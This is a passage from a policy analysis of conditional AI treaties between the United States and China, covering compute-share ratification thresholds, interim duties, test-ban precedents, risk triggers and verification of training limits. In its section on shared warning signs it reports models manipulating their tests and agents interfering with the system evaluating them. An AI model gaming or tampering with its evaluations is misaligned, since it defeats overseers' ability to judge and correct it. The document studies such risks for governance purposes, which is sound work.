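With a threshold of 80 per cent, the treaty can take effect without China, even though the figure sounds as if it requires nearly everybody. American companies could then have to stop while Chinese ones carry on. A threshold of 88 per cent has the same effect as a clause naming the United States and China, because both must join and, once they have, no other state can delay the treaty.

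No such threshold exists under the newest shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That would leave 18 per cent for the rest of the world. China now has a veto only if the threshold is above 90 per cent, but the United States and China together hold only 82 per cent. At 91 per cent, they would also need countries with half of the remaining compute to join, and those countries could refuse.

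If u is the American share and c is the Chinese share, the threshold must be above 100 − c to give China a veto, and no higher than u + c for the two countries to be enough by themselves. A threshold can meet both conditions only if u + 2c is greater than 100. That sum is 105 with the older shares and 92 with the newer ones. A threshold of 88 per cent, chosen in 2025, would have allowed the treaty to start without China by late 2026.

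#### What counts as China's share

China's share also depends on what the treaty counts. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US holds over 70% of global AI compute, widening the gap with China"), reports that China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number. Its share of computing power is lower because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead of location, and puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent of computing power at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but measures electrical power, and gets about 11 per cent.

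| What the treaty counts | China's share | China has a veto if the threshold is above |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips (何) | 18% | 82% |
| Performance of known supercomputers, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 15% | 85% |
| Electrical power of the chips owned (Europe 2031) | 11% | 89% |
| Computing power by location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 10% | 90% |
| Computing power owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% | Just under 95% |

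American negotiators would have a stronger reason than Chinese negotiators to insist on a measure that makes China look large enough to have a veto, because American companies would lose out if the treaty started without China.

All these figures are estimates, and the Chinese ones are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

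An error of that size could change who has a veto. If China has 15 per cent of the world's compute but an official count misses a third of it, the count finds 10 units in China for every 85 elsewhere, and China appears to have only 10.5 per cent. A treaty with a threshold of 88 per cent could then start without China, even though the other states really have only 85 per cent. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could belong to an American firm and do all its work for a Chinese one. The ownership figures leave such rentals out of China's total.

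Shares can also change while governments are still deciding whether to ratify. Capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose a treaty opens for signature with shares of 75, 15 and 10 per cent. Over the next year, 78 per cent of new compute goes to the United States, the share 何 reports for the first half of 2026, and 10 per cent goes to China. Every 100 units of compute at the start become 330, and China's 15 units become 38. China's share falls to 11.5 per cent, so it can no longer block a treaty with a threshold of 88 per cent or less.

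Kyoto's drafters avoided this by fixing the shares in advance. An AI treaty could do the same with a table of national compute on a given date. Governments would argue about the table once, during the negotiations, and no one could gain or lose a veto later by building or hiding data centres. But a fixed table would miss a new AI power. If capacity tripled every year, most of the chips in existence two years later would not be counted in the table.

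If the aim is to bind the United States and China together, naming them is simpler and safer than requiring any share of the world's compute. A share requirement could be added so that the two do not stop while companies move their training runs elsewhere. For example, a clause could require ratification by both countries and by others that together host half of the remaining compute. No small state could then block the treaty, but a country that hosted more than half of the remaining compute could.

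### National laws that wait for a rival

Two countries could also do without a treaty if each passed a law that limits its own companies and takes effect when an official certifies that the rival has adopted equal limits. An American version might read, "This Act takes effect 30 days after the Secretary of Commerce certifies to Congress that China has enacted and is enforcing limits at least as strict." The United States could adopt it like any other law, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Laws whose start depends on a government decision are not unusual. The Niue Assembly's *Nuclear Test Ban Act 2014*, from a small Pacific state, comes into force on a date that the Cabinet chooses, although its commencement clause sets no condition about other countries.

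Under the American version, either China or the Secretary of Commerce can keep the limits from taking effect. A secretary who opposed the limits could keep finding fault with the Chinese law, and one who wanted a deal could certify it too soon. The word "equal" is vague enough to allow either. China might ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP for companies but exempt its army, or set the same limit but inspect nobody. Without an agreement on inspections, the secretary would have to rely on what China published and what American intelligence services could find out.

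Congress tried something similar in 1810, when Britain and France were both seizing American ships. It reopened trade with both countries, but if one stopped the seizures, the president was to proclaim it, and trade with the other would end three months later unless that country stopped too. France's foreign minister wrote that his government was revoking its decrees authorizing the seizures, subject to conditions. President Madison accepted this promise as proof that France had stopped and issued the proclamation, but France went on seizing ships.

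Two such laws can also block each other. Suppose the American law starts when Chinese limits are in force, and the Chinese law starts when American limits are in force. Neither law can start first, so neither ever starts, even though both governments are willing. The solution is for each law to treat its condition as met once the other has passed and is waiting only for it to start. The American secretary could then certify that China has passed a law that will bind Chinese companies as soon as the American limits apply, and both laws could start on the same day. The words "is enforcing" in the illustrative clause above would prevent this, because China cannot enforce limits that have not begun.

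Another kind of law imposes a limit by default and lifts it if a rival acts. In 1992 Congress banned American underground nuclear tests after September 1996, unless a foreign state carried out a test after that date. A similar AI law would apply without certification that China was behaving well, and evidence that it was not would lift the limit. Because the 1992 law referred to any foreign state, India and Pakistan met its condition when they tested in 1998, although neither was America's main nuclear rival. President Clinton kept to the moratorium anyway. The same wording in an AI law could free American companies from the limit because of a single large training run in a third country.

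### When the trigger is stuck

If the test-ban treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the states that had ratified it could ask for a conference, and they could do so again every year. According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book, these conferences decide by consensus on measures "to accelerate the ratification process". The clause does not let them shorten the list of 44 states that must ratify. States cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure to shorten it either, because that procedure is available only after entry into force.

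A future AI treaty could let a conference of the states that had ratified it drop a country from the required list or lower a required share, perhaps after two years. This would work well against a veto that nobody had intended, such as Peru's over the test ban. It is riskier when the veto belongs to a major rival. Suppose the United States ratifies because the treaty cannot start without China, and then Canada, Japan and Brazil ratify as well. If a majority could drop China from the list, those three could outvote the United States and leave it bound without China. To prevent this, the conference would have to decide by consensus, or each state would have to confirm its ratification after any change. With either protection, the United States would probably refuse to go ahead without China, and the treaty would still not take effect.

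A waiver clause lets willing states be bound by a treaty early without changing the conditions for other states. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons in Latin America in 1967, was supposed to take effect only after every state in the region had ratified it and the outside nuclear powers had accepted its protocols. But any government could waive these conditions when it ratified, and the treaty then applied among the states that had waived them. Eleven had done so by 1969, enough to set up the treaty's agency. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver and was not bound until 1994.

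With such a clause in an AI treaty, Canada and Japan could accept the limits at once, while the United States could ratify but keep its protection against stopping alone. The agency could hire inspectors and train them in Canadian and Japanese data centres. But unless the United States or China waived that protection, the companies closest to superintelligence would still be free to continue.

Negotiators can also set different triggers for different duties. The duty to report large chip clusters could begin once ten states had ratified, and the ban on training could begin once those states included the United States and China. If China refused to join, that would hold up only the ban.

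## What signatories must do before the limits apply

An AI treaty that cannot start without China may wait for years, and the other signatories can keep building stronger AI until China joins. The main objection to conditional commitments is that a government gives up nothing by making one, so nobody has a reason to believe it. A president who wants to win the race and is sure that China will never ratify can sign, be praised for it and change nothing. Economists call this cheap talk. Sincere and insincere governments can make the same promise equally easily, so a listener cannot tell them apart.

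The promise could even make the race worse. The president could answer demands for restraint by saying that the United States has already agreed to stop and only China stands in the way, and Chinese leaders could say the same about Washington. Companies would also rush to finish large training runs if existing models stayed legal, as they would under both MIRI texts.

The earlier example supports the objection. Signing is worth 1 + 2q to a state that thinks its rival will sign with probability q, and refusing is worth 1. The state therefore signs whether it puts q at 1 per cent or 90 per cent, and the rival learns almost nothing from the signature. Suppose instead that signatories must do something while they wait, and that this lowers their payoff by c. Signing is then worth 1 + 2q − c, so the state signs only if q is above c/2. If c is 0.4, it must think its rival has more than a 20 per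 cent chance of joining. A state that wants only the praise for signing, and expects the treaty never to take effect, stays out if the praise is worth less than c.

A requirement that slowed research would bring back the danger of stopping alone. Requirements that mainly burden cheats are better. Registering data centres and letting inspectors in would be a small burden for a state that means to comply, but would make it much harder to hide a secret training run.

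The objection that a country might be bluffing is also weaker against ratification than against signature. If the United States ratifies as a bluff, China can halt American AI development by ratifying too. A signature alone doesn't give China that power, because the Senate can still refuse to ratify.

### A very large training run before the treaty starts

Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) forbids a state that has signed a treaty to do anything that would "defeat" the treaty's main aims, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, provided that the treaty's entry into force is "not unduly delayed". This rule binds the United States as customary law.

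The duty is weaker than it sounds. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, explains that a signatory does not have to obey the treaty's terms, that the meaning of "defeat" is unclear, and that no court or tribunal has ever found a breach of Article 18. The standard examples of defeating a treaty are acts that make it largely pointless, such as when a state signs a promise not to fortify a place on its border, then builds a fortress there before ratifying.

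Suppose the United States has signed a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, China has not, and an American company starts a run of 10²⁸. The run probably does not breach Article 18, because the ban does not apply yet and the treaty could still stop later runs once it took effect. The American government could also argue that a company, not the state, did the training. A run that produced superintelligence probably would be a breach, because the treaty exists to prevent that. But nobody could prove beforehand that a run would produce it, and a judgment afterwards would come too late to stop it.

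Some lawyers read the duty more strictly. Rydberg cites an argument that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including the ban on producing the weapons, before it took effect. On that reading, the American run could be a breach. In *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, Klabbers finds that the duty works better for treaties that resemble contracts than for treaties that set general rules, and proposes a test of "manifest intent". Under that test, a government programme to finish as many giant models as possible before the starting date might be a breach, while one company's run might not.

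A government can also end the duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States did this with the International Criminal Court in 2002 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. After ratification, the duty lapses if the treaty's entry into force is unduly delayed, but the Vienna Convention does not define how long a delay must be to count as undue. If China delayed an AI treaty for two years, American officials could plausibly argue that this was too long because AI develops so quickly.

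Negotiators who want signatories to do more before the limits apply have to write that into the treaty. They could, for example, exempt only the models that existed on the day they finished the text. Companies could still train larger models during the wait, but would have to shut them down if the treaty took effect. A company that thought China had a one-in-four chance of joining soon would have to plan for a one-in-four chance of losing its new model. The treaty would have to state this rule explicitly, because under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally apply to acts before it entered into force.

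### Applying part of a treaty early

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states provisionally apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. Rydberg stresses that the chosen provisions are then fully binding. States could apply an AI treaty's rules on declaring chip clusters and admitting inspectors this way and leave the training ban for later. The American government would have to disclose where companies keep their chips, but the companies could go on using them as before.

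If only one rival agreed to apply the ban itself provisionally, it would lose the protection of a membership trigger. If the United States and China both agreed to do so on the day they signed, they would close a dangerous gap, because companies could otherwise race until the Senate voted, which might take a year. Senators might well object. Rydberg reports that the UN International Law Commission's expert on provisional application warned states not to use it to evade their normal constitutional procedures.

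Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a state can also end provisional application simply by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, applied it provisionally, then gave such a notice and stopped in October 2009. In 2014 arbitrators nevertheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for actions it took while provisionally applying the treaty, which it had never ratified.

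Rivals can also exchange pledges outside the treaty. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, but President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter then announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Brezhnev made a similar statement, as did President Reagan in 1982.

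The pledge led the United States to take a missile submarine out of service because a new one would have pushed it over a ceiling, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*. The same article, which is hostile to the treaty, put the Soviet Union at least 250 above the overall limit of 2,250 missiles and bombers. The White House still promised to keep to the terms after the treaty's expiry date at the end of 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Reagan abandoned the limits the following year. Similar pledges on AI would be harder to keep, because SALT II left both countries with thousands of weapons, while most of the AI drafts would stop frontier development altogether.

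### A monitoring network for a treaty not in force

The nuclear test-ban treaty, which still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, is the best example of how much states can build while they wait. Less than two months after it opened for signature in 1996, the signatories set up a preparatory commission, known as the CTBTO after the permanent organisation it is preparing. The commission's job is to have the verification system ready when the treaty takes effect and to persuade more states to ratify.

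The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations record vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories had met the organization's standards by the end of 2025, or 91 per cent of the planned total.

The commission had 325 staff, two thirds of them in verification. Its budget for 2026 is $139.3 million, the same as for 2025, counting one euro as one dollar. It spent more than that in 2025, $158 million, partly because it drew on a capital investment fund. These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. At the price MIRI gives for H100 chips, the annual budget would buy about 4,500 of them, fewer than half the number in what Scher and colleagues class as a large data centre.

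The network has detected all six nuclear tests this century, all by North Korea. The CTBTO (2026) estimates that the smallest explosion the network can detect is about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

In 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China denied it and accused Washington of "fabricating a pretext for resuming nuclear testing", as quoted in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA. The network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO said in a 2026 statement that they were far below the 500-tonne level and that these data alone could not establish the cause. On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but the treaty provides for them only after it enters into force.

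President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear tests "on an equal basis". In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), director Daryl Kimball calls for voluntary measures at former test sites to show that nobody is testing there. Campaigners proposed the same thing in 2005, but some governments dismissed it as premature. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting inspections begin at signature, before anyone has made an accusation.

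During long waits, equipment also ages and signatories lose patience. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024) reports that some older stations face obsolescence and that some signatories regard the network as provisional until the treaty is in force. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier.

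#### Did the unfinished treaty restrain anyone?

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, and fewer than a dozen have been declared or detected since. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, credits it with helping to establish a norm against testing. But the CTBTO has an interest in saying so, and the decline began earlier, with the end of the Cold War. The United States, for example, has not tested since 1992.

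The list of signatories to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that governments expect a treaty to constrain them even before it takes effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only states that have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and none of them has signed it. They could have signed, won some praise and relied on the missing ratifications to keep the treaty from taking effect. The list is weaker evidence that signing restrained the other states, because the states that most wanted to test did not sign.

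An AI commission would have a harder task than the CTBTO. A station in one country can detect an explosion in another because shock waves cross borders, but a training run sends out no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. The commission would therefore need access to sites in the United States and China, and either government could refuse access before joining. It would also have far less time than the 29 years the CTBTO has spent on its monitoring network, which is still incomplete.

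### What one state could do now

Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin before any treaty exists. A state could take most of them alone, but some need a partner.

| Step | Could one state do it alone? | Likely competitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locate and track AI chips | Yes at home, and partly abroad through intelligence | Low, though spies might steal the register |
| Research hardware that can verify a chip's location and use | Yes, but rivals must trust the result | Low, mainly money and engineers |
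| Try out verification with satellite data and public information | Yes | Very low |
| Set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials | No | Almost none |
| Share the locations of large data centres | Yes | Low for commercial sites, higher for military ones |
| Improve security at AI companies | Yes | Possibly a net gain, because it makes theft harder |
| Avoid building covert data centres | Yes, but it could not easily prove it | Potentially high if a rival builds them |

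The less demanding steps do not slow AI development, so they don't address the complaint that signatories would keep racing. But they could help the limits work sooner after taking effect. A country that had started its register of chips years earlier could hand it over on the first day instead of using the 120 days that both MIRI texts allow. Its rivals would also have had time to compare the register with their own intelligence.

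Domestic chip registration is probably the best place to start. The United States could require owners of large clusters to report their chips without taking away any computing power, and the register would also help officials find smuggled chips. Developing verification hardware would not take away computing power either, but one country cannot complete it alone. Chinese officials would have little trust in a device designed only by Americans, particularly if it allowed someone to switch chips off remotely. Engineers from both countries would need to examine the design and try to defeat it.

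A few of MIRI's suggestions could make China less willing to join. Scher and colleagues want advanced chip manufacturing to stay in a small group of countries, which would make chips easier to track. Concentrating it there would also preserve the American advantage, and Chinese experts who already see talk of a slowdown as containment would take that as further evidence.

Avoiding covert data centres is the hardest step to take alone, because a state would give up secret capacity that its rival might keep. It is also among the most urgent. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realise what superintelligence would mean for their power. If that happens before a treaty starts, even an accurate register of commercial chips will omit the chips in those facilities, which matter most.

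## Danger signs and proof of compliance as further conditions

A government may want a treaty to bind its rival but not want to stop its own companies yet, because frontier AI may bring large benefits before it becomes dangerous, and nobody knows when that will be. The government may also refuse to stop without evidence that its rival is complying. Risk triggers and compliance conditions address these concerns, but they are harder to apply than a membership trigger because they require someone to judge whether a model is dangerous or a rival is honest, rather than just count ratifications. The drafters have left much about these judgments open.

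### If-then commitments

Risk triggers come from if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific precaution if tests find a specific ability in an AI model. A company might promise that if its model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, it will stop training until it has better security. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*, according to TIME. Many leading AI companies had by then adopted similar rules of their own, known as responsible scaling policies.

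If states promise each other in a treaty to pause when danger signs appear, they can hold each other to it, whereas a company can rewrite a promise it made only to itself. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can also sign the same treaty, since someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects no pause for decades.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a treaty based on this idea in a TIME article in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point. Companies could still build general-purpose models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control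 was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, the accepted limit for nuclear reactors according to the article.

That limit is stricter than any test could confirm. A regulator would need about 150,000 accident-free years of running a model to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that accidents happen less than once in 50,000 years. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody can yet break an AI model down in that way. The limit also applies to each model separately. If a hundred models each had a yearly risk of exactly 0.002 per cent for 20 years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 4 per cent.

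The March 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues describes the procedure in more detail. The safety institutes would set a compute threshold, which the paper doesn't specify, and could revise it or add other measures. Public testers would examine any model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and the paper makes no exception for an international laboratory like the one in Bilge's treaty.

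If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments must make sure its development stops. This is narrower than the halt in the TIME article, and the difference matters to whichever country is ahead. Suppose an American model reaches that level of risk in January and the best Chinese model is six months behind. If all frontier training stops in both countries, the United States keeps its lead. If only development of the dangerous model stops, Chinese companies can continue until about July, when they reach the same level. Neither country has then gone beyond it, but the United States has lost its lead.

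### If danger comes first

Neither version of this treaty stops anyone until the United States and China have joined and the institutes have then found a danger. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both countries to be effective, but they don't write this into a clause on entry into force.

If the danger appears before the treaty takes effect, no state has a duty to pause and no institute has the power to order a pause. The government whose company built the model can stop alone or carry on with a model its own experts consider dangerous. The discovery might frighten other governments into joining within weeks, but it might also convince some that the model is a decisive weapon, especially if they believe they could control it. Even willing governments would have to agree on audit rules and train inspectors during an emergency.

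Any delay in joining or preparing lowers the chance that the trigger will work. Suppose membership and danger are each equally likely to arrive at any time, at average rates of m and r per year. The chance that membership comes first is m/(m + r). If the average wait is four years for membership and two for danger (invented figures), m is 1/4 and r is 1/2, and the chance is one in three. If the institutes then need a year to get their audits working, danger must also not arrive during that year. The chance of this is e^(−1/2), or 61 per cent, which lowers the overall chance to 20 per cent.

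A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post, which restates the proposal, argues that the condition solves the problem of not knowing when dangerous AI will arrive. The condition solves this only for states that join before then.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting for signs of danger, so MIRI's training limits apply from the start. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so governments may notice only after training has produced it. Governments would then have to control how people use that model as well as how companies train the next one, which would require far more intrusive monitoring.

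### Shared warning signs

A treaty could reduce this danger by acting on earlier signs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on a list of them. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks that they will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but that neither gains if AI escapes control. The signs would include:

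- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave people much less able to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before any model had the ability. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* recommends a similar arrangement, with early-warning thresholds set below "red lines" such as AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval. The red lines come from a consensus statement by scientists who met in Beijing. In *Ahead of Beijing*, staff of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American organization,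 describe presenting a related method at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. The method adapts the way intelligence agencies watch for early signs of a crisis.

A usable clause based on Wagman's list would have to set a level for each sign, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, and a way to measure it. On a loose reading, two of the five signs had already appeared when Wagman proposed them, since the article itself mentions that AI is speeding up AI research and describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

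Rivals could also check some signs more easily than others. A large new data centre is visible from space, but if a model tries to cheat in a test, the company running the test may be the only one that knows. Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" for compliance to make sense.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

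Both versions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty rely on the safety institutes to decide, but neither version includes a rule for what happens if the institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and that development should pause if the institutes determine that it does. The researchers don't say whether training continues while an institute is neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous.

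Many of these cases would depend on the voting rule. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes test each model independently, and each wrongly judges 10 per cent of safe models dangerous and 20 per cent of dangerous models safe.

| Rule | Safe models paused by mistake | Dangerous models allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Either institute can order a pause | 19% | 4% |
| Both must agree to a pause | 1% | 36% |

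The first rule is much safer if the institutes are honest. But it also lets the American or Chinese institute stop the other country's companies by claiming to have found a danger. A compromise would let either institute order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, and require both to agree to extend it. MIRI's agreement has a similar rule for urgent changes to its thresholds.

An institute may also be unable to test a rival's model properly. The most revealing tests need access to secrets that a government will probably show only to its own institute. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to accept each other's results. The United States would then have to rely on a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model was safe, which requires the kind of trust the treaty was supposed to replace. According to the 2025 article in the South China Morning Post, the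 existing network of institutes leaves China out and must bring it in. Brookings reports that participants at international AI meetings in the summer of 2026 generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators beyond the institutes.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear treaties rest on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and studies of a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

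Better tests would help. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables amateurs to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, so training would stop if the institutes were unsure. But Miotti and Wasil admit that developers cannot yet give such proof, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban.

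### What MIRI would have each side check

Checking for a forbidden training run is a more concrete task than testing for danger. Scher and colleagues devote much of their agreement to verification because they assume that the United States and China won't take each other's word. The limit of 16 H100s on undeclared clusters applies to chips that are in the same place, work on a task together or have fast enough links between them, so an owner can't avoid the limit by spreading a data centre over several connected buildings.

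During the 120 days that countries have to declare their clusters, owners of small ones may have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Each government must keep a register of chip types, numbers and locations, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Owners may destroy broken chips only under supervision, which stops them from reporting working chips as scrap.

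Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a model or running an existing one (inference). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can limit a data centre to inference. Inspectors can also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If they still cannot be sure, the owner must switch the chips off.

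A country that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. If the council approves, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and meanwhile officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, but doing so would look suspicious.

The two countries' own intelligence services would monitor compliance using satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Both governments would promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring or hide sites from it, and the agreement's technical staff would have to share everything they learn with both. All members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

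With this arrangement, each government would in practice decide for itself whether its rival was complying. A government learns more from a clean inspection report if the inspectors were likely to find any violation. Suppose Washington thinks China has a secret project with probability p, and inspections would uncover such a project with probability d. After a clean report, the probability of a secret project falls to p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). If p is 20 per cent and d is 90 per cent, it falls to 2.4 per cent. If d is only 50 per cent, it falls to 11 per cent, and if d is zero, it stays at 20 per cent. A government that must judge compliance before the inspection system exists is close to the case where d is zero, because it can learn only from its own spies and satellites.

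#### A deadline that honest states would miss

An appendix to MIRI's agreement sets out a plan to register the biggest clusters first. The registration dates roughly match how long each cluster would need to carry out a banned training run.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP | When the plan registers it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
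| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This is a sensible order, but it conflicts with the main text, which gives countries 120 days to register everything. Under the plan, officials would still be finding the smallest clusters in the second year. If a treaty's limits lapsed whenever a rival had failed to declare a cluster, they could lapse on day 121 even if both countries were honest. Negotiators would need to distinguish between overlooking a cluster of 20 chips and hiding one of 20,000.

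### From declarations to binding limits

Scher and colleagues also sketch how the two countries could build up trust before either accepts a limit. They call the path hypothetical, and it has six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and declare some of what they find.
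2. They set up secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement, including the training ban, takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
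6. The world builds it under continued supervision.

If the earlier stages took two or three years, each government could compare its rival's declarations from that period with its own intelligence. It would then have some evidence of its rival's honesty before it stopped anything in the fourth stage. A compliance condition would fit naturally between the third and fourth stages. Both sides could agree to start the ban once trial inspections had succeeded at, say, ten data centres in each country.

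However, the sketch contains no such test and no dates. A government that wanted to delay could keep finding fault with the trials. Companies could keep building stronger models through the first three stages, which would make the later checks harder.

### Progress without larger training runs

Algorithms can still improve under limits on compute. By the usual estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, but this is an average, and some advances come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Another such invention could make the permitted training runs dangerous with little warning.

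This is MIRI's reason for restricting research as well as training, but inspectors cannot check research by counting, as they can with chips. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence services to watch many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small group with a new approach might not need many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including ways to find covert projects and monitor high-risk organisations, but ranks them only by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

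Better algorithms also make secret projects smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. They expect inspectors to be able to control declared data centres, by cutting the power if necessary, and to track new chips from the few factories that make them. As violations need less compute, finding already hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. Satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it needs about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three.

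Many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Most of those 1.1 million may be in ordinary use, but 1% of them would make a cluster of 11,000. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a treaty tracked every new chip, untracked chips would have to be found only once, when the treaty began. A government that starts tracking chips earlier leaves fewer to find.

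More capable models also make compliance harder to verify. In 2025, inspectors could largely ignore inference, because models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Once a model can do AI research, simply running it may break the agreement, so inspectors must find out what it is working on. Scher and colleagues warn that verification could become much more expensive or even impossible if AI advances far enough before the limits begin. Waiting for danger signs can therefore make it harder to meet the condition that compliance be proven.

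### Verification tools in 2026

Domestic regulators already have tools for supervising cloud companies, but those that rival states would need are still in early research, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). These include chips that record their own use and mathematical proofs of what a training run did. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop controls on the chips themselves, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and colleagues think adding such controls to existing chips might take only one to two years once governments know where the chips are.

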